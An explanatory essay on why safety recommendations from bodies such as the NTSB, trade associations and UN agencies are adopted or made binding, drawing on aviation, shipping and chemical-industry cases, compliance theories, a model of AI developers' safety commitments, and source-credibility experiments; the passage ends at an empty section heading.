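# Why some safety recommendations are adopted by industry and made binding, and what the issuing body contributes

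## What safety recommendations are and how they can become binding

A safety recommendation is a published proposal for reducing a danger. The company, regulator or state that receives it can legally refuse it. Accident investigators, engineering societies, trade associations and United Nations agencies all issue such proposals, on subjects ranging from cockpit alarms to the testing of AI models. Some spread across a whole industry and become part of treaties and statutes, while others go unused for decades. The issuing body may account for part of this difference, but it is hard to establish how much.

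In the United States, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can make rules for aircraft. Since 2008 the board had urged the FAA to require ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the aircraft around them and sounds an alert. The FAA had not done so by 29 January 2025, when a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The board's chair, Homendy (2026), said in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* that the receiver would have given the helicopter's crew 48 seconds of warning instead of none, and the jet's crew 59 seconds instead of 19.5.

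The board asked again after the crash. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The department must give reasons for a refusal but does not need the board's consent. By September 2026 the board had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 answers unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*), and the FAA had still not indicated whether it would write a rule on ADS-B In.

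### Adoption and compliance

In this exchange the NTSB is the *issuing body*, the organisation in whose name a recommendation appears, whoever drafted it. The FAA is the *addressee*, the party that the issuing body asks to act. Often someone other than the addressee would do the work. Here airlines and private owners would have to buy the receivers, and the board wrote to the FAA because it can compel them to. Other recommendations from the same investigation went to the Army, the Department of Transportation and RTCA, a private body that writes technical standards for aircraft equipment. The European Union's *Directive 2009/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), on accidents at sea, has investigators address their recommendations to whoever is best placed to act, from shipowners to international organisations.

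*Adoption* is an addressee's decision to follow a recommendation. *Compliance* is actually doing what it recommends, whether or not the addressee has announced anything. A recommendation becomes *binding* when a treaty, law or contract legally obliges the addressee to follow it. An addressee can adopt a recommendation without complying, or comply without adopting it, so adoption and compliance need to be counted separately.

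Readers could easily confuse them in British records. Addressees in Britain have the same freedom to refuse and the same 90 days to reply, and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) then grades the reply. The AAIB's *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018) explains that "adequate" means the promised action should solve the problem, not that anybody has carried it out. For recommendations from before 2019, even "closed" does not mean the work is complete, and in some of those cases the addressee plainly never intended to do it.

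The grade given to a response can also change without any change in the law. In 1995 the NTSB asked the FAA to require size-appropriate restraints for infants on aircraft, and the FAA proposed an education campaign instead. According to the NTSB's *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51* (2004), the board graded that response unacceptable. It changed the grade to acceptable in 1999, after the FAA had taken a first formal step towards a rule, and back to unacceptable in 2004, when the FAA abandoned the rule. A tally made in 2000 would have counted the response as acceptable, although the FAA never issued a rule.

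The FAA reasoned that if parents had to buy a seat for a child under two, some would drive instead, and driving is more dangerous than flying. The board objected that the FAA's estimates rested on incomplete information. But UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths it prevents* (2003) describes a study by Newman and colleagues that reached much the same conclusion as the FAA. If they are right, the refusal saved lives. An uptake rate measures influence, and a recipient with good judgment will sometimes lower it by rejecting a recommendation.

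Companies also sometimes act before any official decision. Homendy told the Senate that American Airlines has fitted ADS-B In to its entire fleet of more than 300 Airbus A321s, with no mandate in force. British investigators prefer that a firm fix a fault during the investigation, in which case they issue no recommendation. Some of their quickest successes are therefore left out of counts of recommendations.

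The chemical industry provides the opposite case, in which firms adopted recommendations with little evident benefit. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, created Responsible Care, a set of codes with over 100 management practices in areas such as pollution and plant safety. Adoption among members was 100 percent because membership required it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxicity-weighted emissions with those of other chemical firms from 1990 to 1996. They found no evidence that members improved faster. In some of their models members improved more slowly, but that result was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms.

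Emissions measure the result the codes were meant to achieve, not whether firms followed them. Each firm set its own targets, so a firm could have followed every practice in the codes and still polluted about as much as before. Members graded themselves with no required outside check, and the association had expelled none of them.

### Who issues recommendations

| Kind of issuing body | Example | What it proposed, and to whom |
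|---|---|---|
| Accident investigator | NTSB | ADS-B In receivers, to the FAA |
| Learned society | Institute of Navigation, London, with its French and German counterparts | Separate lanes for ships in the Dover Strait, to the shipping world |
| Trade association | Chemical Manufacturers Association | Responsible Care, to its own members |
| Classification society (a private body that sets technical rules for ships and certifies ships against them) | Lloyd's Register | Rules for hulls and machinery, to shipbuilders and owners |
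| National regulator | FAA | A separate seat for a child under two, to parents |
| UN agency | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Guidelines on the safe management of ships, to governments and shipping companies |
| Scientific panel | The committee of biologists under Paul Berg | A pause in certain gene-splicing experiments, to fellow researchers |

These bodies differ in prestige and in how they can get their recommendations adopted. The NTSB has the evidence from the wreck but cannot require anyone to adopt its recommendations. A classification society has commercial influence, since an owner may find an uncertified ship hard to insure. The FAA could require child seats but chooses not to, and "strongly recommends" that parents buy the extra ticket, KTVZ reported.

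A trade association is a more unusual case because it belongs to the companies it addresses. Nash observes that associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The chemical industry fitted that description, and King and Lenox cite figures showing that favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990.

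### Four routes to obligation

**Treaty.** States can write a recommendation into a new treaty or an amendment to an existing one. Diplomats use "adopt" in a different sense, meaning that a conference has settled a convention's text, which does not yet bind anyone. According to the IMO's *Conventions*, governments must first formally accept the text, although many shipping treaties now count silence as consent to technical amendments.

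**National law.** A legislature or regulator can write the recommended measure into its own rules, or it can pass a rule that names the outside document and makes it binding. The second method is called incorporation by reference. American states have used it with the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

Insurers and ports can make a safety standard a condition of doing business. An insurer may cover only ships that a classification society has certified, or a port may admit only ships that meet a given standard. The shipowner can still refuse to comply, but then loses the insurance or the cargo the ship would have carried through that port. If an insurance policy includes the condition, it is also binding as a term of that contract.

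Safety recommendations can become binding through contracts or public funding. Chemical firms had to follow Responsible Care as a condition of membership in their trade association. A government that pays for research can attach safety rules to the grant, as the US National Institutes of Health did for genetic engineering in 1976.

Legislators can change a recommendation's wording when they write it into law. When the House of Representatives took up the ALERT Act after the Washington collision, the NTSB reviewed the bill in detail. The board had asked for working ADS-B In receivers, with an audible alert, on all aircraft in airspace where they must already broadcast their position. The bill as introduced required only that certain aircraft carry equipment "capable" of receiving the signals, and it left much of the rest to a committee. The board's staff suggested that Congress order the FAA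 to carry out the recommendation and cite it by number, as Congress had done after the investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX. The House revised the text, and on 25 March the NTSB (2026) wrote that the actions it now required would, when complete, address the board's recommendations. Anyone counting recommendations that became law has to decide whether wording like that of the first version would count.

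The IMO has no power to enforce its shipping conventions. Enforcement falls first to the *flag state*, the country that registers a ship and whose law governs it. If a Greek owner registers a tanker in Liberia, Liberia must ensure that the tanker complies with the treaties Liberia has joined. The flag state also penalises offences committed in international waters.

Because a flag state may be far away or lax, treaties add a second check called *port state control*, which allows a country's officials to inspect foreign ships in its ports. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, inspectors normally accept a ship's certificates. If they have clear grounds to believe that the ship's condition does not match those certificates, they must keep it in port until it can sail safely. An owner who registers a ship with a lax flag state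 can therefore still lose days of trade if inspectors detain it in a port such as Rotterdam.

### Separating the issuer's effect from other causes

Suppose that recipients follow nine in ten of one body's recommendations and three in ten of another's. The difference is weak evidence that the first body's standing led recipients to follow its recommendations, for reasons that political scientists who study treaties have explained.

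High compliance with a treaty may mean only that the treaty required little, because states choose their treaties and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a school-board member who favours budget cuts. She attends orchestra concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and in a district that has cut nothing. She counts equally few wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

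According to this argument, the important feature of an agreement is its *depth*, meaning how far it makes a party depart from what it would have done anyway. An illustrative model has two countries that start from tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side can threaten two periods of retaliation, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A record of shallow agreements is therefore weak evidence of how deep ones would fare.

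The same reasoning applies to issuing bodies. A respected body may have a high uptake rate because it recommends what those it addresses were already about to do. That habit may even have earned it some of its respect, in which case the uptake led to the respect rather than the other way round. Controlling for depth is the obvious solution, but it requires estimating what would have happened without the recommendation, and Downs and colleagues concede that their own estimates of this are crude.

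Disasters also make it hard to tell whether a recommendation led to a law, because one accident can produce both the recommendation and the will to act on it. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, did much to ruin the chemical industry's reputation and so helped to bring about Responsible Care. It also alarmed legislators. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the association devised its code at around the time Congress was debating amendments to the Clean Air Act, and that the code has much in common with the accident-prevention duties Congress then imposed. The industry and Congress could have arrived at similar measures because both were reacting to Bhopal, so the dates alone don't show that an industry recommendation became law.

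ADS-B In is an unusually clear case because the issuing body stayed the same throughout, so the NTSB's standing cannot explain why Congress moved toward a mandate after a collision killed 67 people. The board had argued for the equipment in 2008 and got no rule. In December 2025, eleven months after the collision, the Senate voted unanimously for a mandate, which then fell one vote short in the House. On 17 November 2026 negotiators from both chambers agreed in principle to require the equipment, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reported that the provisions on military aircraft were still unresolved in early December.

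The Senate's bill required ADS-B In receivers in exactly the classes of airspace the board had named. The crash prompted the bill, and the text of this requirement seems to have come from the board, although the receivers were already on the market and Congress might have thought to require them without the board's help.

Comparing those who sign up with those who stay out does not solve this problem. The firms in Responsible Care were already larger, better known and dirtier for their sector than the rest before the code could affect them. Such comparisons can also understate a treaty's effect, because, as Simmons points out, states outside the treaty may absorb its norms. Something similar may have happened in the chemical industry, where non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to these firms.

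Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this problem. An experiment can isolate the issuer's effect by changing only the name on a proposal and keeping the wording the same, but the subjects are rarely deciding for a ministry or a shipping line. The rates at which accident investigators' recommendations are adopted cover many real decisions, but they mix easy requests with hard ones. Treaty procedures show when refusal starts to have consequences, and theory suggests which motives to look for. A historical case lets a researcher follow one proposal for decades, see who drafted it and who resisted, and check whether it was already advancing before the disaster, but people mostly write histories of proposals that were adopted. The record of AI companies and governments is the most direct evidence for anyone drafting AI safety recommendations now, but it covers only a few years.

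## Theories of why companies and states follow advice they may refuse

American Airlines fitted ADS-B In receivers that no rule required. Its managers may have found the NTSB's evidence convincing. They may also have expected Congress to require the receivers eventually, or hoped that safer aircraft would attract passengers. A count of adopters would be the same whatever the motive, but each motive leads to different guesses about which other airlines would buy the receivers and whether it mattered that the advice came from the NTSB.

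Scholars have proposed at least six explanations for why companies and states follow recommendations they could refuse. The explanations are easiest to compare by asking what stops a company or state from acting. A company may not know that a hazard is serious, may be willing to act but unsure what others will do, or may have all the information it needs but still lose money by acting.

### Information from a credible source

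Officials who have to regulate something they don't understand tend to ask experts for advice. Haas (1992) used the term *epistemic community* for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field who share certain values, a view of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. The experts who worked to protect the ozone layer are one example.

In this theory, experts gain influence because officials are uncertain. A minister who does not know what a hazard will do cannot tell what is in the country's interest, so whoever explains the hazard can change what the minister wants. Institutions act out of habit, however. In the 1970s, for instance, Norway's oil ministry applied to offshore rigs the safety regulations it had earlier applied to tankers. Haas thinks officials often look for help only after a crisis. Once experts hold posts in ministries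 and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis that brought them in.

How much a warning should sway its recipient depends on how often the issuer raises false alarms. Suppose a company can spend $4 million on a measure that removes a hazard, which would cost it $100 million if real. If the company initially believes there is a 2 percent chance that the hazard is real, its expected loss is $2 million, so it should not buy the measure. The measure is worth buying only if that probability exceeds 4 percent.

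An issuing body that has warned about 90 percent of real hazards and 30 percent of false ones now recommends the measure. Out of 1,000 suspected hazards like this one, 20 are real and 980 are not, so the body would issue 18 correct warnings and 294 mistaken ones. Each warning therefore has an 18 in 312 chance of being correct, or 5.8 percent. This raises the company's expected loss to $5.8 million, so it should adopt the measure.

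If the body instead warned about 70 percent of false hazards, it would issue 704 warnings, of which the same 18 would be about real hazards. A warning would then raise the probability that a hazard is real to only 2.6 percent, so the company should refuse the advice.

So an issuer can be wrong in 94 of every 100 warnings and still be worth following, provided the measure costs little compared with the loss it prevents. With these figures, the company should follow any issuer that catches 90 percent of real hazards and raises false alarms in fewer than about 44 percent of harmless cases. Warnings from three separate bodies with the 70 percent false-alarm rate would also just suffice if each had reached its conclusion independently, a condition that committees relying on the same studies don't meet.

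If companies and states adopt recommendations mainly for the information they convey, the issuer's record should matter most in borderline cases. It should matter little when the measure is very cheap or when they can check the evidence themselves. Recommendations from an unknown body should then be adopted about as often as those from a famous one. A company that already knows more than the issuer should not respond to the recommendation.

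Haas acknowledges limits to the theory. Officials sometimes consult experts only to justify a policy they have already chosen, and when experts split into factions, politics usually decides the outcome. Countries have also responded differently to the same scientific consensus. Expert agreement can even end cooperation, as it did in talks on international commodity agreements, where new research persuaded governments that they had no joint gains to make.

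To show that experts had influence, a researcher has to identify which realistic alternatives their advice ruled out. It also helps to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. The evidence is thinner than the theory's fame suggests. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases.

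### Coordination on a visible rule

Sometimes companies and states already accept that a hazard is real and only need to know what everyone else will do. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go wherever the other will go. A sign suggesting that separated shoppers meet at the information booth solves their problem, because each can assume that the other has seen it too. The sign makes the booth a *focal point*, the option people expect each other to choose because it stands out. It doesn't matter who put up the sign or whether the booth is a good place to meet.

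*A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) applies this idea to legal rules. Economists usually treat law as a way to deter bad behaviour through penalties. McAdams points out that in a coordination problem a rule can work without penalties, because people who expect others to follow it will want to follow it too. If two separated people are trying to meet, a front-page newspaper story about one of three possible meeting places could draw them both there, even if neither trusts the newspaper. Governments have some advantages in creating focal points, such as publicity, but private bodies can also create them.

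Two ships approaching head-on in a narrow channel face a coordination problem. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass safely and each gains 1. If one keeps right and the other left, neither gains anything. A captain who thinks the other ship is more likely than not to keep right should also keep right. An issuing body that recommends keeping right only has to raise captains' estimates of that probability above one half. Captains will then follow the rule without inspectors, because breaking it would leave them worse off.

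This still works when the parties disagree about which rule is best. Suppose that both ships keeping right is worth 3 to one captain and 2 to the other, while both keeping left is worth 2 and 3. The captain who prefers left now needs to be more than 60 percent sure that the other ship will keep right before following that rule is better than risking a failure to coordinate.

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, give the Olympic Games as an example. The International Olympic Committee, a private body that no state controls, chooses the host city. Countries compete to host the Games, but the losers don't stage rival games after the choice is made.

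Guzman and Meyer also classify the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control as a coordinating agreement. Under it, 27 countries harmonised their inspections of foreign ships. The classification is doubtful because a port might attract more trade by inspecting less strictly than its neighbours, which would give it a reason to break the agreement.

An established custom is harder to change. If every ship keeps left, a captain who switches alone will be in the path of oncoming traffic, so an issuer who wants ships to keep right has to change everyone's expectations at once. McAdams argues that a legal rule can do this even without penalties.

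The theory predicts that prestige will matter less than visibility, and laboratory tests support the mechanism behind this prediction. A recommendation from an obscure body should succeed if everyone has heard of it, while different recommendations from two famous bodies should weaken each other, just as Schelling's couple cannot settle on the lost-and-found office as a meeting place if the store has several. Compliance should also be high where nobody is checking. Traffic lanes for ships offer a partial test, since a captain can sometimes save time by ignoring them.

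### When safety costs the adopter more than it returns

Many safety measures mainly benefit someone other than the company that pays for them. Suppose two firms run neighbouring chemical plants, and a leak at either plant would do most of its damage next door. A safety measure costs the firm that adopts it 4, saves that firm 1 and saves its neighbour 5. One firm's gains and losses are then:

| | Neighbour adopts | Neighbour refuses |
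|---|---|---|
| **Firm adopts** | 2 | −3 |
| **Firm refuses** | 5 | 0 |

The firm is better off by 3 if it refuses the recommendation, whatever the neighbour does. The same is true for the neighbour, so both refuse and gain nothing, although each would gain 2 if both adopted it.

A credible warning will not help here, because both firms already know the figures. A focal point will not help either, because a firm is better off by 3 if it refuses, even when it is certain the other will adopt.

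An inspector could change the outcome. A firm saves 3 by refusing, so if the inspector audits each firm with a probability of 0.2 and always detects a refusal, the penalty has to exceed 15 (3 divided by 0.2). With a probability of 0.05, it would have to exceed 60. Rare inspections therefore require penalties that courts may be unwilling to impose and small firms may be unable to pay.

The two firms might also police each other. Each could follow the recommendation as long as the other does, and stop for good if the other stops. A firm that cheats then gains 5 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 2 every year. It doesn't gain by cheating if it values next year's income at 60 percent or more of this year's. But each firm has to be able to see what the other is doing, and in an industry of fifty firms, one firm's refusal may not be worth ending the arrangement over.

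An issuing body can therefore fill a gap in knowledge on its own if the companies and states it advises have reason to believe it, and it can settle a coordination problem if enough of them notice its recommendation. When a safety measure is expensive, somebody must be able to make refusing it worse for a firm than adopting it. A test of which problem a recommendation faces is whether a firm would drop the measure if it were sure that all the others had adopted it, as the owner of the chemical plant would but a ship's captain would not.

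### What can make refusal expensive

The remaining four explanations can each be read as an account of where that missing 3 might come from.

Companies and states may follow advice because they feel obliged to. The international lawyer Thomas Franck argued that states obey rules they could break with impunity when they believe that the rules came about through a proper process. Clear wording, consistent application and a rule-making procedure that states already accept all strengthen that belief. On this view, countries that helped to draft a recommendation should follow it more often than countries that did not, even when it is expensive and nobody checks whether they comply. The same experts should also get less compliance for the same text if they wrote it in closed meetings, which would separate the effect of legitimacy from that of expertise. The explanation becomes circular if researchers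 call a rule legitimate because states obey it, so a fair test has to measure legitimacy beforehand, for example by surveying officials.

Companies may also adopt a recommendation to head off a law. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert, political scientists who studied self-regulation in European industry, are among those who say this happens in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning under the threat that the state will legislate. If a voluntary measure costs a firm a quarter of what the law would, the firm saves money on average by adopting it when doing so lowers the chance of the law by more than 25 percentage points.

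One firm in a large industry can seldom affect legislation much. Each firm would like the others to placate the legislators, so a trade association usually has to organise the effort.

If firms follow recommendations to avoid legislation, adoption should rise while a credible bill is pending and stall when the bill dies. Firms would do little more than was needed to satisfy legislators. The threat should work best when a law is likely but still avoidable, since firms that think it inevitable have no reason to try to prevent it, although they may prepare for it early. The issuing body should matter mainly if legislators would accept its recommendation in place of a law, or copy from it when they write one.

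A third source of pressure is reputation. Customers and neighbours often cannot tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so an accident at one firm damages the reputation of all of them. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analyse voluntary programmes as clubs that address this problem by giving members a label that outsiders cannot use. The label gives firms a reason to join, even if they then do nothing. Potoski and Prakash therefore expect clubs to change behaviour only if they check on their members, through outside audits, published results or penalties.

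Responsible Care fits that prediction, since it required no outside audits and did not detectably reduce its members' emissions. The theory also implies that the issuing body's name has direct commercial value, because a label is worth more if customers recognise it, and that companies with well-known brands should be the first to join.

Daniel Drezner argues that governments with large domestic markets, above all the United States and the European Union, decide which international standards take hold. Foreign firms and smaller states follow because they need access to those markets. A standard spreads when the large-market governments agree, but disagreement between them may lead to rival standards or a common text that nobody enforces. In his account, international organisations provide a place to negotiate but have little effect on the outcome.

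Drezner's theory is unusually easy to test because one UN agency issues recommendations on many subjects while its standing stays about the same. If the theory is right, the agency's recommendations should be adopted only where the large markets agree, and exporters should adopt them before firms that sell only at home. If a respected agency's recommendations spread even when the United States and the European Union disagree, that would be evidence against the theory.

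### Why states leave some rules non-binding

Governments that accept a recommendation still have to decide whether to put it in a treaty or leave it as *soft law*, written norms that create no legal obligation. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that soft law is often the better choice. In their account, a rule's legal hardness depends on whether it is obligatory, how precise it is, and how much authority a third party has to interpret and apply it. States can relax any of these separately.

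According to Abbott and Snidal, states prefer soft law when a full treaty would take too long to negotiate or intrude too far on their sovereignty. Soft law also suits governments that are unsure how a rule will work out, or that want different things and need a compromise. Hard law works better when a state could profit from breaking its promise and the others want assurance that it won't.

Guzman and Meyer define soft law more narrowly, by its lack of binding force. They reject the common claim that states choose it to reduce their risks, because a non-binding agreement makes it easier for both a state and its partners to back out.

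Another theory is that states may prefer soft law because breaking a treaty causes a net loss. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other party, but a state that breaks a treaty loses some of its reputation without any other state gaining what it lost. A binding treaty makes violations rarer but increases the loss from each one, so states that expect violations anyway may prefer a softer text. Soft law is also easier to revise. If a rule goes out of date, a state can depart from it with few consequences and press the others to accept a better one.

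For simple coordination problems, Guzman and Meyer admit they have no general explanation, because any visible rule will work. Small conveniences may decide the matter, such as the fact that junior officials who know the subject can often conclude a non-binding agreement without the approvals a treaty requires. Abbott's *International “Standards” and International Governance* (2000) similarly attributes differences in how states and private bodies govern technical standards to differences in the problems those standards address.

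If these accounts are right, a recommendation that only coordinates behaviour can work for decades without becoming binding. One that calls for costly safety measures would either become binding or fall out of use, unless refusing it had other serious consequences. Governments would also be slower to write recommendations into treaties where technology changes quickly.

Not every recommendation develops into a treaty, however. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding instruments often work against each other. For instance, a government that dislikes an existing treaty might promote a competing set of guidelines.

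### A model of AI safety commitments

Companies can also enforce their own promises by agreeing in advance to a penalty for breaking them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines this possibility in an early formal model of AI safety commitments. Two teams race to finish a series of development steps and win a large prize. At each step, a team can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. If the winner skipped precautions, a disaster may destroy everything it has gained.

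In the main runs, a team that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast. Two reckless teams then do better on average than two careful ones if the probability of disaster is below one third, because at one third, 1.5 times the two-thirds chance of avoiding disaster is 1. If the probability exceeds about 78 percent, careful teams prevail without any intervention. Between those values, as with the two chemical plants, both teams would gain if both were careful, but recklessness still spreads.

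Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever is doing better. They first let teams punish all recklessness by slowing the offender down. When punishment burdened the punisher little and slowed the offender a lot, it also suppressed risk-taking at low probabilities of disaster, where both teams would have gained from taking the risk. When punishment was less efficient, recklessness remained common across much of the middle range of probabilities.

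The two teams could then promise each other, before the race began, to take precautions. The promise held only if both agreed, and only teams that broke a promise faced punishment. This produced better results in both situations. When the risk was low, teams that openly declined to promise came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful teams made promises, kept them and punished partners who broke theirs. These teams also skipped precautions whenever a rival refused to promise, so refusing gave the rival no advantage. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

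This result depends on the punishment. When punishing harmed the punisher too much relative to the team being punished, teams appeared that made promises and broke them. The model therefore gives little support to voluntary commitments that carry no penalty.

The model's pay-offs cover only the racing teams, so they leave out any harm a disaster does to the public. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, recklessness would benefit everyone taken together only when the probability of disaster was below one sixth, rather than one third. Cheating is always detected in the model, whereas a real company may be able to hide what it skipped. The simulated teams also learn by copying one another over many races, but companies developing a powerful technology may have only one race.

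The model also has no issuing body, because every team already knows exactly what counts as a precaution. Real companies would have to agree on that before they could punish anyone for breaking a promise, including which tests to run and which results should stop a release. Choosing among several reasonable definitions is partly a coordination problem, and a published recommendation could solve that part even if its issuer could not punish anyone.

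## Experiments on whether the source of advice changes behaviour

Companies might accept a shared definition of precautions more readily from one issuing body than from another. Experimenters have tested for this kind of effect by giving people the same message attributed to different sources.

### A trusted name and a distrusted one

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles on disputed questions. An article saying that a practical atomic submarine could be built was credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and to Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper, in others. In a survey five days earlier, 94 percent of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1 percent had rated Pravda trustworthy.

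The main results come from 244 article readings by the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Hovland and Weiss counted the students who moved towards an article's position and subtracted those who moved away from it. The net shift was 23 percent for trusted sources and 6.6 percent for distrusted ones. The students learned as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, so they still read the articles carefully but were less willing to accept the arguments of sources they distrusted.

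The gap varied a lot by topic. On atomic submarines, the net shift was 36 percent for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda. On whether television would close cinemas, it was 17 percent for a film-gossip columnist and 13 percent for *Fortune* magazine. Perhaps students relied on the source for nuclear engineering because they couldn't judge the subject themselves, but felt able to make up their own minds about cinemas. That would fit the theory that a source matters for the information its name conveys. But each figure is based on only 25 to 36 readings, and Hovland and Weiss did not test this explanation.

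Hovland and Weiss gave no student an unsigned article, so their experiment could not show whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or Pravda's name made it less so. They leaned towards the latter. If they were right, a new, unknown issuing body might be almost as persuasive as a famous one, provided that nobody distrusts it.

Four weeks later the gap had closed. The net shift had fallen to about 12 percent for trusted sources and risen to 14 percent for distrusted ones. Many students could still name the source when asked, including 55 percent of those who had initially disagreed with a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss therefore suggested that the gap can close without people forgetting the source, because they may only stop thinking of it when the subject comes up.

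They also expected the gap to persist if something reminded people of the source. A recommendation usually has its issuer's name on the cover, so an official who rereads it is reminded of the source, but one who half-remembers the idea while drafting a bill is not. Because a proposal can take years to become law, the issuer's reputation may matter less by then than it did at publication.

### Advice from a spinner

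*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) used a game in which following a message could cost players money, unlike changing an opinion. The game, which game theorists call hawk/dove or chicken, resembles two drivers meeting at a crossroads. Each player chooses either to insist (hawk) or to give way (dove). If only one insists, that player earns $2 and the other earns nothing. If both give way, they earn $1 each, and if both insist, they lose $1 each.

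Before each round, a message recommended that one player in each pair insist and the other give way. A player did best to give way if she thought the other was more likely than not to insist. If both players expected the other to follow the message, both did best to follow it, but one of them earned nothing that round. This is a harder test of focal points than two ships meeting in a channel, where both captains are happy once they agree on a side.

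Ninety-five undergraduates played about nine rounds each, with a new opponent every time. In some sessions the message came from a spinner that the experimenter spun in front of everyone. In others a fellow student, the "leader", wrote it on a blackboard. Some leaders were chosen by lottery and others for scoring highest on a quiz about a recent election. The experimenters secretly gave the leaders the spinner's sequence of messages to write, so that only the source differed.

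| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lottery | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

The first row gives the share of choices that would have matched the messages if the players had seen them. The spinner, which everyone knew to be random, accounted for 14 of the 25 points between no message and the quiz winners. A human leader chosen by lottery added 9 points, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Choosing the leader by merit added 2 more, too few to distinguish from zero. The gap between the quiz winners and the spinner was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and with two sessions per condition, one unusual group could have produced part of it.

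These results support the focal point theory's claim that visibility can produce much of a recommendation's effect even when its source has no authority. They are weaker evidence against the prestige explanation, because winning a quiz confers very little prestige.

The players also came to see the message as a standard of fairness. On a seven-point scale, they rated opponents' choices 5.3 for fairness when they followed the message and 4.5 when they didn't. They minded most when an opponent who was supposed to give way under the message insisted instead. Evidently a message can gain a little legitimacy just by being there, even if a spinner picked it. This makes it hard to tell whether people follow a rule because they expect others to or because they feel they should.

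Eckel and Wilson (2007), in *Social learning in coordination games*, found that status mattered. Their game had two stable outcomes, one that paid more but was risky to aim for and one that paid less but was safe. Without help, players in such games usually settle on the safe one. Everyone watched the choices of one agent, to whom the experimenters had given high or low status based on a trivia quiz. Players reached the higher-paying outcome more often when this agent had high status.

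A made-up example shows why status might matter more in this kind of game. Suppose two firms can each adopt an ambitious safety standard or keep the present one. Keeping the present standard is worth 7 to a firm whatever the other does. Adopting the new one is worth 10 if the other firm adopts it too and nothing otherwise. A firm should then adopt only if it is more than 70 percent sure that the other will. If people expect a recommendation from an unknown body to win over 65 percent of firms and one from a respected body to win over 76 percent, only the respected body's recommendation is worth following. A small difference in standing can decide the outcome if it moves expectations across the threshold, and make almost no difference otherwise.

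### An adviser who profits from the advice

Many issuing bodies have an interest in what they recommend. A trade association would like its members to avoid regulation, and a classification society earns fees from certifying ships. Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, tested whether such an interest makes advice less effective.

Pairs of students in Pittsburgh each chose among three options, a, b and c, and earned money only if their choices matched. Matching on a paid each student $3, on b $2.50 and on c $2. Without advice, all 20 students chose a, the obvious option. When the experimenter advised a different group of 18 to choose b, half of them did. Any two students from the first group would have matched, but two drawn at random from the second would have matched less than half the time. The advice did harm because it competed with a choice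 that was already obvious to everyone. Any body that recommends a second standard where an adequate one exists runs the same risk.

In the next version, a third student made no choice but received 5 points if the other two both chose b. Even without advice, 61 percent of the players now chose b, apparently out of consideration for the third student. The share rose to 63 percent when that student advised them to choose b, and to 81 percent when the same advice came from an outsider with nothing to gain.

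Pairs matched on b in 75 percent of groups with neutral advice and 31 percent with interested advice. Some of this gap was due to chance in who met whom, since the expected rates based on individual choices alone were about 66 and 39 percent. But when success depends on two people both following advice, a modest difference in how many follow it becomes a larger difference in how often they succeed.

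The difference between 63 and 81 percent is less solid than it looks. Each kind of advice went to only 32 players, and the difference was significant only at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test. The instructions also told players that the neutral adviser "understood the game very clearly" but did not say this about the interested adviser, so players may have been responding partly to competence. Kuang and colleagues also had students play a second round. Of the 18 who had first played without advice, 83 percent then followed the interested adviser, as large a share as had followed the neutral one in the first round. The main analysis excludes the second rounds because the order of play affected the results.

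If the effect is real, independence from the people who gain from a recommendation would help an issuing body be believed, separately from its expertise. A company whose recommendation also suits its own business might then do better to have someone else issue it.

### Asking people to give something up

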